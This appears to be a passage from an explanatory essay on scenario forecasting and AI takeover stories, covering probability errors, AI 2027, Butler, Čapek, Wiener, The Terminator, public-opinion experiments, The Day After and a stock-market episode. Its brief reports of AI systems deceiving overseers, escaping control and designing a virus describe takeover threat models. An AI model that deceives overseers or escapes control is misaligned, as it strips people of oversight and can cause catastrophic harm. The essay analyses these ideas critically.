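But steps are rarely independent. Suppose all ten depend on whether investment in a technology stays high, which has a 50% chance. If it does, each step has a 95% chance of succeeding, and if it doesn't, each has a 65% chance. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is 0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.65^10, or about 31%. When one step succeeds, it is a sign that investment is high and that the others will probably succeed too.

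The same outcome may also come about in other ways, as the table shows.

| How the outcome can happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance | 11% |
| Ten steps that all depend on investment | 31% |
| Ten independent steps, each with a backup that works half the time if the step fails | 35% |
| Any one of four independent routes, each with an 11% chance | 37% |

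The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* advises readers to ask how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. This is a good way to judge the exact story, but not its outcome, which may not depend on those details. For example, the race ending of *AI 2027* includes a biological weapon, but Eli Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors consider the deaths of almost everyone "overdetermined" once people have handed control to AI systems with the wrong goals. The weapon is just one possible method, so someone who doubts it has a reason to reject that version of the ending, but still has to consider the others.

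Tversky and Kahneman warned that scenarios make people underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, it is easy to picture a careful plan succeeding, because the plan is a single chain of likely steps. But it can fail in dozens of ways, each too improbable to make a good story, and people tend to underestimate their combined probability.

### Splitting an event until it looks impossible

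A critic can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. If someone splits each of the ten 80% steps in two and gives each half 80% as well, the overall probability falls from 11% to about 1%. Each half would need a probability of about 89% to keep the overall figure the same. People are often reluctant to give numbers that high, so longer lists tend to produce lower overall probabilities.

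In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about a 2% chance of surviving all six. Trump won the nomination the following year. This doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but the method had a clear flaw. A candidate who had survived the first four stages would be much stronger than he had looked in August, so his chance at the fifth should have been well above 50%. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this error the "multiple-stage fallacy".

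Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but modest changes in them can still change the result a lot. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six such probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) to estimate the risk that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The result was about 5%, but raising the two 40% figures to 57% would double it. By May 2022, Carlsmith's estimate had risen to more than 10%.

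### Why people write detailed scenarios anyway

A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely to come true. Herman Kahn used scenarios about nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s to make planners face questions they could avoid in a general discussion, such as what a president would do after losing one city. His 1965 book *On Escalation* describes 44 steps from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. A government could use them to check whether it had options between surrender and all-out war, even if it didn't expect a real war to follow every step.

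Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, used scenarios to question an official forecast. In the early 1970s most of Shell's managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. Wack's team worked out what that would require. Companies would have to find huge new oil fields very quickly, exporting countries would have to keep pumping even when they had no use for the extra money, and nothing could go wrong in a system with almost no spare capacity. Business as usual was itself a story with several unlikely steps that nobody had written down. In late 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Shell's planners later said the scenarios had helped the company respond faster than its rivals. That is plausible, but they were judging their own work, and at only one company.

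Lifland defends *AI 2027* by arguing that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to disagree with and build on. He told AXRP that the team tried to make the story as plausible as possible for its level of detail. For example, the team had to choose a specific goal for the AI, though Lifland recalled giving that choice only about a 10 or 20% chance of being right.

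He also explained why a scenario shouldn't always choose the most likely next event. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any month, it most likely won't happen, so a story written that way would never include it. But over two years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises, though he admits that each additional one would have given critics another improbable detail to attack.

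When Lifland and his coauthors tried to write an ending in which humanity took as long as it needed to make AI safe, they found that they couldn't think of a realistic way for governments to agree to that. The hopeful ending they published needs some luck. They included two endings partly so that readers wouldn't think they were certain of disaster. But Lifland said that a scenario makes the subject feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument does, and the experiments on imagination suggest that this feeling can raise people's estimates of how likely an event is without any new evidence.

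### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

The best evidence in favour comes from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that began in 2011. In its first year, the organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course on using scenarios. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that these forecasters were more accurate than those with no training. The course taught people to consider more possible futures and to make sure the probabilities of competing outcomes added up to 100%. Its success therefore doesn't show that reading or writing a single vivid story helps.

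*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes an earlier experiment without that check, in which he asked experts to work through detailed scenarios about the future of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, they rated so many outcomes as highly likely that their probabilities added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected, apparently because they could imagine how almost anything might happen.

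Considering several possibilities may still help with overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgements by 1,894 national security officials. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. They were especially likely to put too much faith in false statements. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. Friedman recommends that intelligence analysts always weigh several hypotheses instead of forecasting a single outcome. However, the study used quick survey questions and didn't test scenario exercises.

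In Mullins's review of old forecasts, those based on scenarios and games came true less often than those that extrapolated numerical trends. The evidence that scenario planning helps companies is mostly case studies like Shell's, and companies whose scenarios were useless have little reason to publicise them.

Readers can also use a scenario without treating it as a forecast. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which subject experts and skilled forecasters read about hypothetical crises and estimated the chance that each would escalate. The same method would work for *AI 2027*. A group could assume that China has stolen a leading model and estimate how likely the American government would then be to take control of the company that built it. To estimate the likelihood of the whole sequence, the group would also have to estimate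 the chance of the theft.

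## What do stories of machines taking control do in public debate?

A takeover scenario is a story in which machines or AI systems gain control over human affairs against human wishes. The race ending of *AI 2027* is one, and writers have published others since at least 1863. People use them to explain a danger, demand a ban, raise money and criticise the companies that raise it. Experiments give little support to the common complaint that such stories distract the public from the harm AI does today, though they have tested this only on individual readers. The effects on governments and markets are much harder to establish.

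### From Butler to *The Terminator*

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, a local sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's new theory of evolution to machines. He was almost awestruck by the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. He argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves. He expected this to take "ages", and thought the machines would treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs. He also imagined a marriage between two steam engines, so he may not have been entirely serious.

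In the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920 and first performed in Prague in 1921, a company mass-produces artificial workers, who revolt and wipe out almost all of humanity. The workers are made of something like flesh, not metal. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* explains that Čapek's brother Josef coined the word "robot" from the Czech for drudgery or servitude. Čapek had seen what new weapons did in the First World War, and Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* reports that he told a London magazine that "the product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." But he complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots, when he was more interested in the people.

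*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) turned the story into an engineering argument. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He thought people dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed a machine could do only what its maker had put into it. But programs that learned to play checkers were already beating their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener worried most that a machine might act faster than people could understand what it was doing, so that they might not realize they should switch it off until it was too late.

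*The Terminator* (1984) reached a far larger audience. In the plot summary in EBSCO's *The Terminator (film)*, a computer defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a third world war to destroy humanity. The imagined takeover, which took ages in Butler's letter, is instant in the film. Wiener had given a reason why it might happen faster: electronic machines, unlike steam engines, could make decisions faster than people.

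### What the stories make vivid and what they leave out

A story can help readers picture an abstract risk. To explain why a machine that follows its instructions might still cause a disaster, Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's moral was that people had better be sure that a machine's purpose is what they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it." The example makes his argument easier to follow, but it doesn't show how often such mistakes will happen or how bad they will be. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence, but added that being easy to talk about doesn't necessarily make a risk the greatest one.

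Writers can also make the machine responsible for what people did. In *The Terminator*, as quoted in the study guide Shmoop, a soldier from the future explains the war by saying that the defence computers were "trusted to run it all", and then one of them "decided our fate in a microsecond." He doesn't mention who trusted them, but somebody must have ordered the system, connected it to the missiles and removed the people who could have refused to fire. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, warns that such descriptions can hide the human decisions behind a system.

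But a takeover plot doesn't require this. In *R.U.R.* the managers put robots in charge of the assembly lines and treat the robots' fits of rage as a product defect. In *AI 2027* a committee of executives and officials decides whether to keep using an AI that may be deceiving them.

These stories also make the outcome seem inevitable. Butler wrote that the machines' supremacy was "simply a question of time" and that no truly philosophical person could doubt it. *AI's False Gods* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, finds the same assumption in talk about AGI. People say that if one company doesn't build it, another will, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists.

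A takeover story can also be used to argue for emergency measures. Butler wrote that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed" against machines, with no exceptions. He said that anyone who objected that this could not be done only proved that people were already slaves. He counts every practical objection as evidence for his argument, which makes it impossible to refute.

A more recent example is a *New York Times* opinion article of September 2026, which asked readers to imagine rogue AIs that escape from their computers and design a virus. One option it considered was "Shut it all down, now". In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing AI companies over copyright, dismisses this idea on the grounds that no technology has ever faced a comparable ban in advance. Governments did agree in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in war, but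 giving up one kind of weapon is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up AI research. The newspaper article itself warned that a ban would have "ruinous side effects", and it also discussed milder measures, such as investigating AI accidents the way officials investigate air crashes.

Fear of superintelligence may lead some readers to want every country to stop building it, and others to want the United States to build it before China does. The AI Now Institute says that warnings about extinction have strengthened the case for export controls by encouraging the idea of an arms race. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a paper on public discussion of AI, suggests that stories of doom might also inspire violence, and gives the example of a man who attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early 2026 and tried to set fire to the company's headquarters. This one case is weak evidence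 of how most readers respond.

### Do warnings advertise the technology?

People who say a product could end the world are also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. The AI Now Institute quotes OpenAI's statement that it is hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society, and "equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society". Either way, the company that builds it would matter enormously. The institute argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

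The historian of technology Lee Vinsel made a similar complaint in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts but presents them as reasons for fear. Such criticism helps advertise the company it seems to oppose. His examples include critics of social media who accepted that technology companies could control people's behaviour, although the best evidence for that power was often the companies' own sales talk.

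Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how such claims work. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), by Borup, Brown and colleagues, calls expectations "performative", meaning that they help shape the future they describe. For example, when a funder pays for a result that a laboratory has promised, the laboratory has to deliver it, rivals start similar projects to keep up, and suppliers plan for the demand. Eventually, it becomes risky for anyone in the field to act as if the promise were false.

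This can happen whether or not the promise is realistic. Chipmakers and their suppliers planned for decades on the expectation that chips would keep improving on the schedule of Moore's law, and this helped keep the law true. Some promises in AI research turned out worse. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says the field's name has been a marketing term from the start, coined to label a funding proposal that covered several different problems. Early researchers then promised more than they could deliver, and funders in the United States and Britain made deep cuts after critical reports in 1966 and 1973. In the 1980s, according to the AI Now Institute, the American government spent a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of fear of Japan, and the programme failed to meet its own goals.

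Bender also argues that when scientists talk earnestly about thinking machines, they draw on their audience's familiarity with science fiction. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell says he thinks *AI 2027* rests on ideas from two writers of speculative fiction. Vernor Vinge's "Singularity" is a moment when machines improve themselves beyond human control, and H. P. Lovecraft's shoggoths are servants that rebel against their masters.

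Farrell's essay also contains better evidence than any advertisement does that fear of AI has helped the industry. OpenAI's founders said they chose a non-profit structure because commercial pressure might lead developers to take risks that could end in human extinction. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they thought it was becoming careless. Two of the leading AI companies therefore exist partly because their founders worried about where AI development might lead. This doesn't mean they invented the worry to attract investors, and Anthropic's founders could have raised money with less alarming stories.

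The charge of criti-hype is fair only if the critic repeats a false claim about what a technology can do. The AI Now Institute supported its doubts with a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. It also endorsed the argument that AI can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made. That argument was hard to defend by the end of 2026, after AI systems had proved conjectures that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Whether scaling up current methods can produce AGI remains an open question.

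### Morris's classification

Morris, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, offers a framework for comparing these stories by how good or bad AI looks in them (valence), how well it is said to work (effectiveness), and how fast things are expected to change (trajectory). She finds four common types in the American media.

| Type | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
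| Hype | Very positive | Strong | Fast |
| Doom | Very negative | Strong | Fast |
| Denial | Very negative | Weak | Slow |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow |

The table shows why the AI Now Institute groups boosters and doomsayers together. Hype and Doom differ only in whether the result is good, and a listener to either will conclude that AI is powerful and coming soon. Morris thinks this leads people to trust today's systems too much. She also criticises Denial for combining two claims, that AI doesn't work and that its rapid adoption will do harm, but these are compatible. Epic's sepsis tool worked badly, and that was a problem because hospitals had adopted it.

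Morris's criticism of Normalcy is more relevant to forecasts of disruption. She counts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay as a Normalcy story and argues that such stories can leave the public unprepared by making people think they have more time than they do. She cites an Anthropic model that found many serious security flaws, and AI's solutions to old problems in mathematics, as evidence that AI is on a steeper path. These are good evidence of what AI can do, but much weaker evidence of how fast firms, courts and hospitals will change. Morris's framework allows for this distinction by dividing trajectory into technical progress, adoption and impact, but her four types combine them again.

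### Do warnings about extinction distract people from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its complaint is that worry about a future takeover draws attention away from biased software, faked images and lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated various harms.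 The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who had read about existential risk.

| What people rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | | +0.12 |
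| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

"Significant" here means the result passed the usual 5% test after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses. Without that adjustment, a few results would pass by luck.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed the threshold and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

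*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by a writer who takes existential risk seriously, treats the result as settling the matter. It notes that Hoes called the existential threats "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, so she was hardly biased in their favour. That makes the finding more credible, but it is about people who had just read five headlines. A person can worry more about two dangers at once, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore leaves the question open for funding, expertise and institutional agendas. To answer it, researchers would have to follow budgets and legislation over several years.

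Takeover stories may also fail to move many people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. Polls have found that around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, but they rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. Americans and others rarely searched the web for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

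Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several reasons. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives, which the researchers think is why *AI 2027* felt unrealistic to most readers despite getting media attention. These explanations are plausible, but the message test didn't examine each one separately. The study aimed to find out how campaigners could win support for regulation, so its results show which warnings are persuasive but don't rank the dangers themselves.

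Trippenbach and colleagues' results are compatible with the experiments in which vivid detail made an event seem more likely. People in those experiments already knew what an election or a heart attack was, whereas readers have no experience of a superintelligent machine. Reading *AI 2027* can also make someone more worried without leading them to write to a politician.

### *The Day After*

The best-studied case of a frightening scenario reaching a mass audience is *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack and its effects on ordinary people in Kansas. The American network ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! It’s Only a Movie!’*, puts the audience at about 100 million, or 62% of the households watching television at the time.

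Many people expected the film *The Day After* to turn the public against the arms race. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after it, and found little of the expected shift in opinion. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned one set of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked about other things, including how much people thought about nuclear war and whether they believed their own political actions could help prevent it. They concluded that the film had affected viewers in ways the published polls had missed.

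Both results can be right. Someone who already knew that nuclear war would be terrible could watch the film, think about it for days, and still hold the same view of how to prevent it. Neither study could randomly assign people to watch the film. Those who chose to watch may have been more interested in the subject, and almost everyone else heard about the film from the news.

President Ronald Reagan saw the film before the public did. He wrote in his diary, which Mental Floss quotes, that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed." He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Opponents of nuclear weapons saw the film as an argument for getting rid of them.

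People sometimes give the film part of the credit for the treaty Reagan signed with the Soviet Union in 1987, which abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. It may have influenced him, but we can't tell how much from the order of events, because other events could also have contributed. In the autumn of 1983 he also attended a Pentagon briefing on America's plans for nuclear war, which he found sobering, and intelligence soon suggested that Soviet leaders had seriously feared an American attack. Mikhail Gorbachev, who negotiated the treaty, came to power in 1985.

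Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After* among the films that mobilised the public. They say it succeeded because many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, a film about an AI takeover would probably have less effect until people had seen a serious AI accident.

### *AI 2027* in Washington

*Prospect* wrote in June 2025 that bold claims are the best way to get attention in technology, and gave *AI 2027* as its example. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on developing it.

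In July the administration published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite as an example of policy that favours speed over reducing risk. *AI 2027* tells a roughly similar story, in which officials become keener to beat China, but it can't have created the administration's preference for speed. Vance had already told a summit in Paris that February, two months before the scenario came out, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The scenario reached a reader with real power, but there is no sign that it changed the policy or made officials keener to beat China.

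The scenario had a clearer effect on how commentators discuss AI. A dispute between two small groups of authors became a standard way of describing the whole subject. According to Farrell, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein presented *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* as different visions of the coming years, and others then complained that neither fitted what they saw.

### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

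On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, an investment newsletter, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. Citrini introduces it as a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, AI agents have become so good that companies replace office workers in large numbers. Those workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut costs by buying more AI. By June 2028, American unemployment has passed 10% and share prices have fallen by more than a third.

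American shares fell by about 1% the next day. Shares in companies that the scenario named as likely losers, including the delivery firm DoorDash and the card company American Express, fell much further. Several news reports blamed the newsletter.

President Trump had also announced a higher worldwide tariff over the weekend, after the Supreme Court struck down his earlier ones. Anthropic said on the Monday that its coding tool could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language important to IBM's business, and IBM's shares fell about 13%. Investors had been selling shares in software companies for weeks because they feared competition from AI.

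Economists try to separate such causes by comparing a share's return with what the overall market would lead them to expect:

abnormal return = R − βM

Here R is the share's return that day, M is the market's return, and β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. If the market falls by 1%, a share with a β of 1.2 should fall by 1.2%. If the share falls by 6% instead, its abnormal return is −4.8%. Subtracting the expected return removes the effect of news that affects every company, such as a tariff, as long as the news affects this company in the usual way. It can't remove the effect of other AI news that came out at the same time and threatens the same companies.

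The newsletter probably contributed to the fall in share prices, because the companies named in its scenario had large falls. But this doesn't show that investors believed the scenario. Some may have sold because they expected others to panic. The scenario also contained hardly any new facts about the companies, so the price changes are evidence of what investors were thinking about, but very weak evidence about unemployment in 2028.

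### The case for telling the story

Defenders of takeover scenarios argue that a concrete story shows where its author might be wrong. Butterick's essay illustrates this, although he thinks such stories are unhelpful. When he read about rogue AIs that escape and then design a virus, he judged the two steps separately. He thought the escape was plausible because something like it had already happened in a security incident that July, but he found the virus less plausible. A general warning about "loss of control" would not have given him separate steps to judge.

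Readers can also check a story with dates in it. *AI 2027* set out a schedule, which made it possible to work out that events were running behind it. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and 2023 passed without it. Wiener reported in 1960 that friends who worked on chess programs expected them to reach master level in 10 to 25 years. The program Belle earned a master's rating 23 years later, in 1983. Butler's "question of time" has no deadline, so nobody can show that he was wrong.

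*Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article responding to *Nature*'s editorial, defends talk of existential risk by arguing that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. This is a good reason to investigate the risk of a takeover, but it doesn't establish how much to spend on preventing one. Unless the probability is also considered, the same reasoning could justify almost any measure if the imagined disaster were bad enough.

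The charge that warnings are marketing is also harder to sustain now that so many come from people who don't run AI companies. Butterick mentions workers at an AI company who posted gloomy messages in September 2026 about AI possibly wiping out humanity. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

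Outside evaluators have been more measured. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. It agreed, which suggests it wasn't only trying to frighten people. But it agreed mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

In November 2026, Qiushi, the theory journal of China's Communist Party, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which said that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. The party has no interest in raising the value of American AI companies, though it can use fear of AI to argue for state control of the technology. These groups aren't fully independent, because they read many of the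 same experiments, but no single commercial motive can explain why all of them are worried.

### Who benefits from a story, and whether it is true

A story can be useful to the person who tells it and still be true. Firms that sell smoke alarms benefit when people fear fire, but house fires are a real danger. The teller's motive does affect how much a listener should learn from the warning.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI system is dangerous. The table uses Bayes' rule and invented figures to show how a warning should change that estimate.

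| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that gains from being feared | 80% | 60% | 13% |
| An evaluator with nothing to gain | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| An employee who risks losing a job | 30% | 3% | 53% |

The company's warning is very weak evidence of danger, because the company would probably have given one even if there were no danger. But the warning doesn't lower the estimate below 10%. It would be evidence of safety only if the listener had some reason to think the company was less likely to speak up when the danger was real. A self-interested motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but showing that a system is safe still requires examining the system.

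Reassuring stories deserve the same treatment. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if legislators think change will be slow, and so does an official who would rather not deal with the subject this year. A writer known for deflating hype could lose credibility if the hype turns out to be justified. The same company can tell investors that its product will transform the world and tell regulators that it is just another tool, and neither statement should count for much. These motives don't show that change will be fast. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on evidence about hospitals, factories and earlier technologies, and the quality of that evidence doesn't depend on who finds it comforting.

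Reassuring words can also mislead. Prospect's reviewer was sympathetic to *AI as Normal Technology* but worried that "normal" suggests AI will behave in ways people understand. AI can go wrong in ways that electric motors could not. For about a day in May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered questions on all sorts of subjects by bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Farrell makes a related objection to the paper's use of history, which is that past technologies spread slowly partly because of huge political struggles over who would gain and who would lose. A gradual change can therefore still be very rough for the people living through it.

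A prediction of gradual change depends on unwritten steps, as did the official forecast that Shell's planners questioned. For AI to transform law only by the 2040s, for example, courts would have to keep holding human lawyers responsible, clients would have to keep accepting the expense of paying them, and new firms that relied mostly on AI would have to fail or stay small. Each step seems reasonable, but all of them have to happen. Because Narayanan and Kapoor haven't written a scenario, nobody can grade their view year by year, as the *AI 2027* team does with its own.
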